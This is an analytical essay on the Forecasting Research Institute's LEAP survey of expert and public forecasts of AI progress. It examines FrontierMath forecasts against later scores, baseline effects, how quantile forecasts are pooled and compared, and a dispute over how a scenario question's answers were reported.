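Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030. To account for experts who answered exactly 90%, they averaged the share who answered 90% or more with the share who answered more than 90%. The share who answered 90% or more must therefore be slightly higher than 23%.

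The experts disagreed more about the later dates. The middle half of their central forecasts ran from 27% to 38% for the end of 2025 and from 60% to 90% for the end of 2030. Those with high forecasts tended to cite recent gains and the ease of training AI on mathematics, since a computer can check the answers. Those with low forecasts doubted that there was enough good mathematical data or that AI companies would care about this test for long.

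For several months, the median expert's forecast of 31% looked very accurate. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29% in August 2025, which was still the record in FRI's working paper in November. On 11 December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and reported a score of 40.3%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of a separate survey by the website AI Digest, gives 40.7% as the final figure for the year. FRI's rules also rely on Epoch's reports, so FRI's final figure should be close to this.

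The result was ten points above the experts' median central forecast and just below 41.3%, the upper end of the range. More than three-quarters of the experts gave central forecasts that were too low. The public did worse: the result was well above their median 75% value. One person who gave the experts' three median values would have a penalty of about 9.4, compared with 16.3 for the public's medians and 32.6 for entering the 19% baseline three times.

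The 421 people who took AI Digest's survey did better still, with a median forecast of 40% made about a year before the deadline. Most came from the website's newsletter and its followers on X, and most had five years' experience in AI or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their FrontierMath forecast alone doesn't show that they are better forecasters than LEAP's experts. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where their median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

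### The best score now, and a corrected test

Progress since then has been much faster than the panel expected. In June 2026, Epoch scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That is higher than both the median expert's central forecast for the end of 2030 and the 75% value for the end of 2027. The score also makes it harder to attribute the progress to OpenAI's access to the problems, since Anthropic is a competitor.

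The current record is probably higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98% on Tier 4, which FRI left out because it is harder. That is ten points above Claude Fable 5's score. Epoch also ranked GPT-6 Astra first on its index of mathematical ability in September, according to its *AI in math*. If GPT-6 Astra has also passed 90% on the easier tiers, the outcome that about a quarter of experts expected by the end of 2030 arrived more than four years before that date.

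However, the 87% is a score on a different version of the test. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, a review that used AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in those tiers, which leaves 295. About 43% of the original 300 were therefore corrected or removed.

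FRI's first fallback covers this kind of change and calls for using the April 2025 version, errors included. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. If all 128 faulty problems had wrong official answers, someone who solved every problem correctly would score only 57% on the old version. The real ceiling is probably higher, because some of the errors may be harmless and a model may sometimes make the same mistake as the problem's writer.

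The choice of version could greatly change how accurate the forecasts look. The median expert's 55% for January 2028 is already at least 32 points too low on the corrected test, but it could turn out to be nearly right on the original, where the 75% for January 2031 might be impossible to reach. The old version is still available, so FRI can follow its own rule, and it has good reason to because panelists read that rule before they answered. But the rule was presumably meant to stop Epoch from making the test harder or easier, and FRI would be paying for scores on problems known to be wrong. The January 2026 result doesn't depend on this choice because the correction came five months later. Even so, the 40.7% probably understates how much mathematics the best model could do.

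### Does a shared baseline help?

LEAP showed everyone the same starting figure of 19%, so disagreement about FrontierMath should mostly reflect different expectations. In AI Digest's survey, forecasts differed partly because people had different information about the present. AI Digest updated some of its reference figures several weeks after the survey opened, so some people forecasting SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, reasoned from a record of 55% when the latest was 72%.

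But a mistake in a shared figure can mislead everyone who relies on it. In the first wave, FRI's question about jobs included a table that gave the total for blue-collar work in May 2024 as 4.53 million jobs, when the correct figure was 4.18 million. FRI had printed the correct growth rate, 2.67%, underneath, but anyone who calculated the rate from the totals would have concluded that these jobs had grown by 11% in a year.

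Even a correct figure can mislead people who stay too close to it. One expert wrote in a rationale that FrontierMath scores had been rising by about five points every couple of months. At that rate, the score would rise from 19% in April to about 40% by January 2026, almost exactly the result. The median expert predicted only a little over half that rise. The baseline may have pulled the answers down, or the experts may have thought progress would slow. Another panelist wrote that the fastest progress was already over.

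AI Digest's survey offers weak evidence that forecasters pick a growth rate and apply it to whatever baseline they are given. The record it listed after the arrival of OpenAI's o3 model was 24%, and the median forecast was 40%. LEAP's experts started from 19%, and their median forecast was 31%. Both medians are about 1.65 times the baseline. This could equally be a coincidence, because the two groups were different and forecast over different lengths of time.

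A more accurate baseline would not always make a forecast accurate. AI Digest also asked about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was partly out of date. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Most of the error came from underestimating growth. Epoch AI calculates that someone who started from a more accurate $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

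FRI could measure how the baseline affects forecasts by showing it to a random half of the panel and comparing the two halves' medians. If the half that didn't see it gave more varied answers but a median closer to the eventual result, FRI would have a reason to stop showing the baseline, or at least to ask for a first forecast before revealing it.

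## How answers are combined: AI-assisted working hours

In the third wave, FRI asked what percentage of US working hours generative AI would assist at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. (Generative AI produces things like text, images and code.) The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%. From the same answers, FRI also publishes three ranges that each measure something different: 9% to 30%, 9% to 28%, and 7.3% to 34.6%.

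### A baseline that doubled

No official record shows how long people use AI at work, so the figure has to come from a survey. FRI plans to use the Real-Time Population Survey, in which Bick, Blandin and Deming have asked American workers about AI every quarter since August 2024 (*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 2025). If there is no new edition when FRI needs one, it will choose a similar study. If none is suitable, it will ask LEAP's panelists to estimate the true figure on the day, a method it calls dynamic resolution.

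Workers report their AI use in brackets, such as one to four hours a day, so the survey can't measure hours exactly. The researchers calculate the lowest and highest totals consistent with each worker's answers and report the midpoint, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, a page in the St. Louis Fed's economic database. Someone who used AI for one to four hours on each day of a five-day, 40-hour week would have between 5 and 20 assisted hours, with a midpoint of 12.5 hours, or 31% of the week.

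FRI told panelists that the share was 2.0% in September 2024 and that this was the midpoint of the study's range. But the question also gave the range as 1.3% to 5.4%, which has a midpoint of 3.35%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the 2% came from an earlier version of the study. A later version gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecast of 18% was nine times the baseline panelists saw, but only a little over four times the later midpoint.

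The revision matters even more for the forecast with the nearest date. The median expert expected 4% of working hours to be AI-assisted at the end of 2025, twice the baseline on the page, but on the revised figures the share had already reached 4.1% a year earlier.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the newest figure, 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026. ALFRED's *Real-Time Population Survey* shows that the series for all employed adults starts in the last quarter of 2024. A straight line from 4.1% in that quarter to 6.3% gives about 5.6% for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of the experts' central forecasts were at or below 5.1%, so if that estimate is roughly right, more than three-quarters of them were too low.

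The experts seem to have expected too much growth. Their median forecast was that the share would double in 15 months, but it rose by only about half in 18. Pinball loss does not account for the starting point, so FRI's scores will penalise panelists for relying on FRI's baseline.

The 18% forecast for 2030 still looks reasonable. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach about 13% by the end of 2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach about 23%.

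Reaching 18% would take heavier use as well as more users. The FRED Blog reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, AI assists roughly 16% of their hours, which would also be the national share if every worker in the country used AI that much.

One panelist pointed out that if AI cuts a five-hour job to 30 minutes, it's unclear whether the survey should count 30 minutes of assisted work or five hours. If it counts 30 minutes, better AI could lower the share of AI-assisted hours.

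### Four summaries of the same answers

These are the summaries of the experts' 25%, 50% and 75% values for 2030:

| Summary | Result | How FRI calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Median of medians | 18% | Takes the middle of the experts' 50% values |
| Spread of medians | 9% to 30% | Puts the experts' 50% values in order and finds the points a quarter and three-quarters of the way up |
| Median quartiles | 9% to 28% | Takes the middle of the experts' 25% values, then the middle of their 75% values |
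| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | Combines every expert's range of outcomes and finds the quartiles of the result |

The spread of medians measures how much the experts disagree. It would shrink to a point if they all had a central forecast of 18%, however unsure they were. The range between the median quartiles measures how unsure a typical expert is, so it would shrink to a point if every expert were certain, even if their forecasts differed widely. The two ranges are coincidentally almost the same for 2030.

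The middle half of the pooled distribution is the widest of the three ranges because it includes both disagreement and individual uncertainty. It is also the only one FRI constructs to contain half the probability. Murphy and colleagues warn against treating 9% to 28% as an ordinary confidence interval, but their wording makes this mistake easy. They write that "the median expert" gives a 75% chance of at least 9%, as if the figure came from one person.

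Unlike the central forecasts, the ranges also show that members of the public were typically much surer of their own answers than the experts were, although they disagreed with one another nearly as much as the experts did. The public's median for 2030 was 10%, with a spread of medians from 5% to 23% and median quartiles of 6% and 14%.

### How FRI pools the forecasts

To build the pooled distribution, FRI first turns each expert's three values into a curve that covers every possible outcome. It uses a beta distribution for percentages, which must be between 0 and 100, and a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit at only one end, such as dollars of investment. It chooses the curve whose quartiles are closest to the expert's, as measured by the sum of the squared differences. Both types of curve have only two adjustable numbers, so they can't always match three values exactly, and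 this step can change a forecast slightly.

FRI then mixes the curves. The pooled chance of any outcome is the average of the chances that the individual experts give it, using the respondent weights. Here is an invented example with two equally weighted panelists, whose answers happen to fit beta curves exactly:

| | Panelist A | Panelist B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% value | 3.1% | 13.4% | 5.4% |
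| 50% value | 7.4% | 29.3% | 13.9% |
| 75% value | 14.3% | 50.0% | 31.6% |
| Mean | 10.0% | 33.3% | 21.7% |
| Standard deviation | 9.0 points | 23.6 points | 21.3 points |

A sees a 74% chance that the share will be below 13.9%, and B sees a 26% chance. These average 50%, so the pooled median is 13.9%. The median of medians would be about 18%, halfway between A's median of 7.4% and B's of 29.3%. The pooled median is lower because A's curve is concentrated in a narrow range of low values, while B's is spread over a wide range.

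With hundreds of experts, the two medians are usually closer. For the share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars in 2030, the median of medians was 20% and the pooled median was 19.2%. For the share of new drug sales in 2040 that will come from AI-discovered drugs, they were 25% and 22.8%.

### Splitting the variance

Murphy and colleagues also calculate how much of the pooled spread comes from individual uncertainty and how much from disagreement. They use the law of total variance, which for a mixture like this one is:

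total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. In the example, A's variance is 82 and B's is 556, so the average is 319. Their means are each 11.7 points from the pooled mean, so the variance of the means is the square of that distance, about 136. The total variance, the sum of these two figures, is 455. Uncertainty within each forecast accounts for 70% of it, and disagreement between the two panelists accounts for 30%.

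For AI-assisted working hours in 2030, 53% of the variance in the experts' pooled forecast came from individual uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between experts. The pooled standard deviation was 22 percentage points. If all the experts moved to the same mean forecast and none became more certain, the standard deviation would fall to about 16 points.

Disagreement grows faster than individual uncertainty as the forecast date gets further away. For the end of 2025, the standard deviation was 5.7 points, and individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance. For 2030, the variance from individual uncertainty is about twelve times as large, and the variance from disagreement is about twenty times as large.

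Across all quantile questions in the first three waves, the experts' split was almost even, with 49% from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. For the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%, which fits the narrow ranges they gave for working hours. This doesn't show whether they were overconfident, which depends on how often the results fall outside those ranges.

The split is an average, so a few people can change it a lot. In the two-person example, B alone accounts for 87% of the variance from individual uncertainty. A panel where a minority gives very wide ranges could have the same split as one where everyone is moderately unsure. The median quartiles are a better guide to the typical expert because very wide forecasts barely affect them.

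### What the curves assume

Panelists never give FRI their views on the most extreme outcomes. Half the probability in each forecast lies below the 25% value or above the 75% value, and the fitted curve determines how that half is spread.

This can make a large difference. B's 75% value is 50%, so B thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a higher share. Suppose FRI replaced the beta curve with one that spreads the probability evenly between the quartiles. If it also spread the top quarter of the probability evenly between 50% and 60%, B's standard deviation would be about 19 points. Spreading that quarter between 50% and 100% instead would raise it to 27 points. Both versions match B's three answers, but the second has twice the variance of the first.

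The split between uncertainty and disagreement is less sensitive to the tail's length, at least in this example. Individual uncertainty accounts for 67% of the pooled variance with the short tail and 71% with the long one. A longer tail raises B's uncertainty, but it also moves B's mean further from A's, which increases disagreement. FRI's percentages may therefore be more reliable than its standard deviations.

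Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be less reliable in the tails. Partly for this reason, they publish the spread of medians and the median quartiles, neither of which needs a fitted curve. FRI could also ask for 5% and 95% values on a few questions and check how well its curves predicted them, although this would make the survey longer.

### Why pooling can make a range too wide

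Even if every curve were exactly right, the pooled distribution could still be misleading. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply, so the answer should fall between their 25th and 75th percentiles half the time. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Ranjan and Gneiting showing that averaging well-calibrated forecasters' probabilities can produce a forecast that is not well calibrated.

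Averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce a miscalibrated one, because averaging doesn't combine what the forecasters know. Suppose an event happens only if two fair coins both land heads, and each of two forecasters sees one coin. A forecaster who sees heads says 50%, and one who sees tails says 0%, so both are perfectly calibrated. If only one coin lands heads, their average is 25%, but the event never happens. If both land heads, their average is 50%, but the event always happens.

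The same thing happens with ranges. Suppose the answer is the sum of two independent numbers. Each forecaster sees one of them and knows how likely each value of the other is. Each forecaster's middle half contains the answer 50% of the time, but the pooled middle half contains it 75% of the time.

This is because the answer's percentile in the pooled distribution is the average of its percentiles in the two individual forecasts. Those two percentiles are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Their average is below 25 when they add up to less than 50, which has a one-in-eight chance. The average is equally likely to be above 75, which leaves a three-in-four chance that it falls between 25 and 75.

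Unlike these forecasters, LEAP's experts share much of their information, including the background material FRI gives them, so pooling should widen the range less than it does here. They may also be overconfident, in which case the extra width would partly correct for ranges that are too narrow. FRI will need many more results to tell which effect is larger. For now, it is safest to read 7.3% to 34.6% as a description of what the panel believes, not as a range with exactly a 50% chance of containing the result.

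### Medians, averages and other rules

Murphy and colleagues use medians for their headline figures and don't present the pooled distribution as the most accurate forecast. They cite aggregation research, including 2023 work by Himmelstein, Budescu and others, in which a simple median does well in many settings.

Extreme answers barely move a median, so using one protects the headline figure from careless or exaggerated forecasts. But it also discards information if the people with extreme forecasts know something the others don't.

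Taking the median of each quartile, as FRI does for its 9% to 28% range, also combines whole distributions. It usually gives a narrower range than pooling, because disagreement doesn't automatically widen it. In the example where the answer is the sum of two numbers, suppose both numbers follow the same bell curve. The median of two values is their average, so this method averages the forecasters' quartiles. The resulting range contains the answer about 66% of the time, which is still too often but closer to 50% than the pooled range's 75%. The pooled range might do better if each forecaster's own range were too narrow.

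Medians also have the drawback that they don't always add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide 100% among three scenarios as 60/30/10, 30/60/10 and 10/30/60. The medians are 30%, 30% and 10%, which total 70%, while the averages are 33%, 40% and 27%, which total 100%. FRI therefore reports averages for its two questions that divide the probability among several outcomes. This choice can affect the headline figure. For example, experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average chance of 23% and a median chance of 20%.

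More elaborate rules give extra weight to people with good records, or push the combined probability closer to 0% or 100% to make up for information that averaging loses. Both need a history of resolved questions to set the size of the adjustment. Only a few questions have resolved so far, so FRI would risk fitting the rule to chance results. It already has the individual forecasts, so it could publish several versions now and compare their scores later.

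### Comparing experts with the public

The experts' median for 2030 is nearly double the public's, but medians don't show how much the two groups' forecasts overlap. Murphy and colleagues use Cliff's delta to measure this. They compare every expert with every member of the public, count the pairs in which the expert's forecast is higher, subtract the pairs in which it is lower, and divide by the total number of pairs. A delta of 0 means neither group's forecasts tend to be higher, and a delta of 1 means every expert's forecast is higher than every public forecast.

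Suppose three experts forecast 8%, 18% and 30%, and four members of the public forecast 5%, 10%, 12% and 20%. The expert's forecast is higher in eight of the 12 expert-public pairs and lower in four. Delta is (8 − 4) ÷ 12, or 0.33.

For working hours in 2030, delta was 0.29. If there were no ties, the expert would give the higher forecast in 64.5% of pairs and the member of the public in 35.5%. The difference is clear, but the two groups' forecasts overlap far more than "18% against 10%" suggests.

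The working paper's summary says that a randomly chosen expert is "16% more likely" than a randomly chosen member of the public to predict faster progress than chance would suggest. This wording is easy to misread. It refers to a delta of 0.16 across the questions with a clear link to AI progress, which means that, without ties, the expert predicts faster progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public in 42%.

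The Mann-Whitney test uses the same count of pairs to estimate how often a gap at least this large would occur if the group labels were random. In the seven-person example, there are 35 ways to choose which three people are the experts, and 22 of them give a gap at least as large in either direction. The *p*-value is therefore 22 ÷ 35, or 0.63, which is no evidence of a real difference. LEAP's delta is slightly smaller, but its *p*-value is below 0.001 because the groups are much larger.

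Testing the three quartiles separately can show where two groups differ. On self-driving taxis in 2030, delta between experts and the public was 0.12 for the 25% values, 0.26 for the 50% values and 0.35 for the 75% values. The two groups differed much more in their high forecasts than in their low ones, which were fairly close.

On 68 forecasts with a clear link to AI progress, the public predicted significantly less progress than experts in 71% of cases and significantly more in 21%. The remaining 9% showed no significant difference (the figures don't add up to 100% because of rounding). The 68 forecasts come from 14 questions and are not independent, since a person who gives a high 50% value for 2030 will probably give a high 75% value too.

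### Do the four professions disagree?

Murphy and colleagues ran the same tests between the four professions, comparing six pairs on 68 forecasts for a total of 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the professions largely predict similar futures, which fits poorly with the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and AI company staff are enthusiastic.

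It is hard to judge whether 32 is meaningfully more than 20, because the tests overlap heavily and a few unusual panelists could produce many significant results. If the comparisons were independent, a total of 32 would be quite unlikely by chance.

The bigger problem is that the groups are small. With about 60 people in each of two professions, delta must be at least about 0.21 to be significant. A true difference of 0.16, the overall gap between experts and the public, would have only about a one-in-three chance of being detected on any one forecast. The tests are good evidence against a huge divide between economists and industry staff, but they can't rule out a modest one. Combining each person's answers into a single score for expected progress would make a modest divide easier to detect.

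All these tests use unweighted answers, so the delta of 0.29 describes a slightly different panel from the weighted medians of 18% and 10%. Murphy and colleagues plan to add weights to the tests. One way would be to weight each pair by the product of the two people's weights instead of counting every pair equally.

### Separating AI progress from its effects

LEAP's variance split shows how much experts disagree, but not what they disagree about. One expert may predict that AI will assist 30% of working hours because they expect the technology to improve quickly, while another may give the same figure because they expect companies to adopt today's systems quickly. Similarly, on LEAP's jobs question, the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if recent trends continued, but the answer doesn't show how much of the difference experts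 attribute to AI.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) address this by asking for separate forecasts for different rates of AI progress. This lets them divide the variance by scenario as well as by person. Several of LEAP's authors worked on the study.

They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasts of US economic growth in 2030:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
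|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 40% | 10% |
| Growth if progress is rapid | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 6.0% ± 0.9 |
| Growth if progress is slow or moderate | 2.0% ± 0.6 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. The average growth forecast for rapid progress weights each person's forecast by the probability they gave that scenario, so A counts four times as much as B and the result is 7.6%. The same method gives 2.24% for slow or moderate progress. The overall mean is 3.58%.

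The variance between the scenarios is 0.25 × (7.6 − 3.58)² + 0.75 × (2.24 − 3.58)², or about 5.39. The variance within them is about 0.66, so 89% of the total variance comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. Of the remaining 11%, about 8% comes from each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario and 3% from disagreement among forecasters within it.

The same two forecasts would look very different under LEAP's method. A's overall mean is 4.4% and B's is 2.76%, so the variance of the means is 0.67, or 11% of the total. The other 89% would count as individual uncertainty. This split is correct, but it doesn't show that most of the individual uncertainty is about AI progress, or why the two forecasters disagree. If B gave rapid progress the same 40% chance as A, the gap between their means would shrink from 1.64 points to 0.56.

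Karger and colleagues found that, unlike this imaginary pair, the real experts disagreed mainly because of their beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of their beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Two economists could agree on the chance of rapid progress and still make very different growth forecasts.

The method works only if each person's answers are consistent with one another. Karger and colleagues fit bell curves to each person's overall forecast and to their forecast for rapid progress, then work out the slow-or-moderate forecast from what is left. If someone expects 3% growth overall but gives a 40% chance to a scenario with 8% growth, growth in the other scenarios has to average slightly below zero, which the person may not have intended. The calculation can also produce a negative variance, which is impossible. The researchers therefore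 check the answers for coherence. LEAP's pooling avoids this problem because it fits one curve to each forecast, but it can't separate the scenarios.

The two studies also have different strengths in recruitment. Karger and colleagues aimed to recruit 150 economists: 50 who work on AI, 50 who work on growth and technology, and 50 who are well known in the profession. Their samples from other fields are much smaller than LEAP's, with 27 industry professionals and 24 policy professionals. Both studies found many of their experts through the same sources, including RePEc, the US Economic Experts Panel and Crunchbase, so agreement between them would be weaker confirmation than agreement between two independently chosen groups.

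FRI can't apply the scenario split to the working-hours question because it asked panelists for only one forecast for each date. Their written rationales give some indication of why they disagreed. One panelist with a high forecast wrote, "I don't think AI tech improvement is needed here", and argued that the result depended on how quickly organisations adopted the technology. Others doubted that current models were good enough. To measure how much each view contributes to the disagreement, FRI would have to ask the question again with the scenarios attached.

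## Three scenarios for 2030 and the dispute over what the answers mean

In the first wave, FRI gave panelists three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, one each for slow, moderate and rapid progress. Each covers research, software, creative work, everyday tasks and robots. Karger and colleagues, who reused the scenarios in their economic survey, print them in full. The table compares some of the capabilities across the three scenarios.

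| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI can handle about half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can handle almost all jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
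| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Do the same in any home in the world, and fix plumbing problems along the way |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, regardless of how widely people use it. A robot that can load a dishwasher counts even if regulators ban it or nobody wants one. However, the AI has to be about as reliable as a human professional, and the computing can't cost more than the professional's pay for the same hours.

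FRI told panelists that progress might be uneven and asked them to judge which scenario fitted best overall. It offered no "none of these" option, so someone who expected AI to stop improving would have to count that as slow progress, and someone who expected machines far beyond any human would have to count that as rapid progress.

### A share reported as a probability

FRI asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress", not how likely each scenario was. The three answers had to add up to 100%. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. For rapid progress, the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%.

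In the original version of their working paper, Murphy and colleagues reported these averages as probabilities. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of slow progress. But a forecast of how people will vote can be very different from the chance that one side will win.

A panelist might be 90% sure that most of the panel will choose "moderate". If that happens, they expect 63% of the panel to choose it, and if it doesn't, they expect 33%. Their expected share is 0.9 × 63% + 0.1 × 33%, or 60%. FRI scores single estimates by squared error, which rewards people for giving their average expectation, so 60% is the best answer to the question FRI asked. Reporting it as a 60% chance of moderate progress would make the panelist look much less sure than they are.

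The same mistake can make an unlikely outcome look more likely. A panelist who is certain progress won't be rapid might still answer 15%, because they expect some colleagues to choose "rapid" whatever happens.

### The criticism and FRI's corrections

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the question soon after the working paper came out in November 2025. Bouchard first objected that FRI had reported the chance of a scenario without explaining that the scenario only had to be the best match of the three. FRI quickly accepted this. Bouchard's complaint that the figures weren't probabilities at all took longer to settle.

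Another forum user, titotal, took up that complaint in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which shows that FRI had mixed up three quantities. Panelists forecast the percentage of the panel that would choose "rapid". FRI described this in a footnote as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", and in the main text it reported the answers as the probability that progress would be rapid.

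The probability of a scenario and the probability that the panel will choose it can differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panelist is 90% sure that the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" by mistake. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

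For the percentage of votes, the example has a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would if it weren't. Someone who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress should therefore expect about 21 votes for "rapid" and answer 37%. (The post gives 35%, which doesn't quite fit its figures.)

Few panelists probably did this sum. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what FRI was asking. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted on the forum that he had misread it. The rationales quoted by Murphy and colleagues are also about AI, not the panel. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while another thought recent progress had been immense. These rationales are only weak evidence of a misreading, though, because anyone predicting the vote must first predict the progress.

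FRI defended the question mainly by saying that it needed one it could score. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI can count their votes. Ezra Karger also argued that the question separates a panelist's own opinion from their forecast of the group's opinion. Even if a panelist will always say that progress is rapid, it is useful to know what they think their colleagues will say.

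That is a fair point about Bob, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what the experts believe. As titotal replied, two panelists with very different beliefs about AI might both answer 50%. One might think rapid progress is as likely as not and the panel will be unanimous either way, while the other might think the panel will choose at random.

By early December, FRI had revised the working paper. FRI originally wrote that the average expert thinks "there is a 23% chance the world most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. In the new version, the average expert expects that 23% of panelists "will say the state of AI most closely mirrors" that scenario. FRI made the same change in its forum post about the survey.

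The new wording matches the question, but it can't correct the answers of people who misunderstood the question. The mistake was also avoidable, because FRI researchers had already described the result correctly. In the economic survey that opened in October 2025, Karger and colleagues told participants that preliminary results showed LEAP's experts expected 22.3% of panelists to choose "rapid".

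### What the 23% can still tell us

How much a panelist's answer reveals about their view of AI depends on how well they expect the panel to judge. Let *p* be the chance they give to rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share they expect to choose it if it doesn't. Their best answer is:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Working backwards from an answer of 23% gives *p* = (23% − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*). Here are the results for some invented values of *a* and *b*:

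| Would choose "rapid" if it happens (*a*) | Would choose "rapid" if it doesn't (*b*) | Chance of rapid progress (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The original report was right only if panelists expected the panel never to disagree or make mistakes, or if they ignored the question and gave their own probability. Otherwise, a panelist who thinks rapid progress is very unlikely could give the same answer as one who puts its chance at one in three.

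But much higher probabilities are hard to fit with the answer. For *p* to be above 50%, *a* has to be below 46%, even if *b* is zero. The panelist would have to believe that rapid progress is more likely than not, but that most of the panel would fail to recognise it. Few people can have believed that about a world where AI wins literary prizes and outperforms every freelance programmer.

So an answer of 23% probably came from someone who thought rapid progress unlikely, whether or not they understood the question. This supports FRI's conclusion that the typical expert expected slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Karger was therefore largely right that the error doesn't undermine the paper's main findings. But it would be wrong to quote the figure as a one-in-four chance, which is how many readers probably remember it.

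The 28% for slow progress is also easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues describe this scenario in one passage as progress levelling off "at close-to-current levels", and in another as AI becoming a widely useful assistant. The scenario itself includes robots that load dishwashers and AI that does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. Someone who read only the first description could easily conclude that more than a quarter of experts expected AI to stand still.

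### A better question, and a possible test

FRI could have avoided most of the confusion by asking panelists both what they believe and what they expect the panel to choose. titotal suggests asking for the chance of each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would agree with them if progress turned out to be rapid. The first answer would show what the panelist believes, though FRI couldn't score it. FRI could score the other two, but the survey would be longer.

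Karger and colleagues made part of this change by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an imaginary expert panel at the end of 2030. They also told participants to allow for uncertainty about AI and for disagreement among the experts. Their method for splitting the variance by scenario requires a probability rather than an expected share of votes.

In February 2026, FRI gave LEAP's panelists a shorter version of the same survey. The table shows the medians, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

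| Group and scenario | Economic survey | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow | 30% (18–60%) | 24% (12–31%) |
| Experts, rapid | 10% (5–20%) | 20% (10–30%) |
| Public, slow | 30% (20–60%) | 28% (20–35%) |
| Public, rapid | 19% (5–25%) | 20% (15–29%) |

The public samples are easier to compare than the expert ones, because both surveys recruited the public from CloudResearch Connect, while the economic survey's experts included far more economists. The public's medians are almost the same in both surveys, but the LEAP answers are much closer together. That would make sense if LEAP was still asking for shares of the vote. Even someone certain which scenario will win should expect some people to choose the others, so shares should be less extreme than probabilities.

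But Karger and colleagues don't give the wording of the LEAP question, and a shorter version of their survey may well have used their new wording. They suggest that different samples and dates could explain the gaps between the two surveys. The experts' median and range for rapid progress were identical to those in LEAP's first wave. If the wording had changed by then, many panelists may have been giving the same kind of answer to two different questions.

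FRI could settle this easily by giving each version to a random half of the panel. Similar answers from the two halves would suggest that panelists had been reporting their own probabilities, which would make the original description of the 23% more accurate than the corrected one.

### One label for many capabilities

Bouchard still objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots, expected a general-purpose one in about 2035. If the slowest option is already ambitious, panelists may take it as the minimum and raise their other expectations to match.

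The comparison isn't exact, because the robot in the slow scenario is neither general nor very reliable. It works only in some homes and sometimes needs help. But anchoring is a reasonable worry, and FRI can't rule it out without testing other descriptions. One of the working paper's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If readers disagree about whether a description fits the present or a distant future, their votes in 2030 will partly reflect how they read it.

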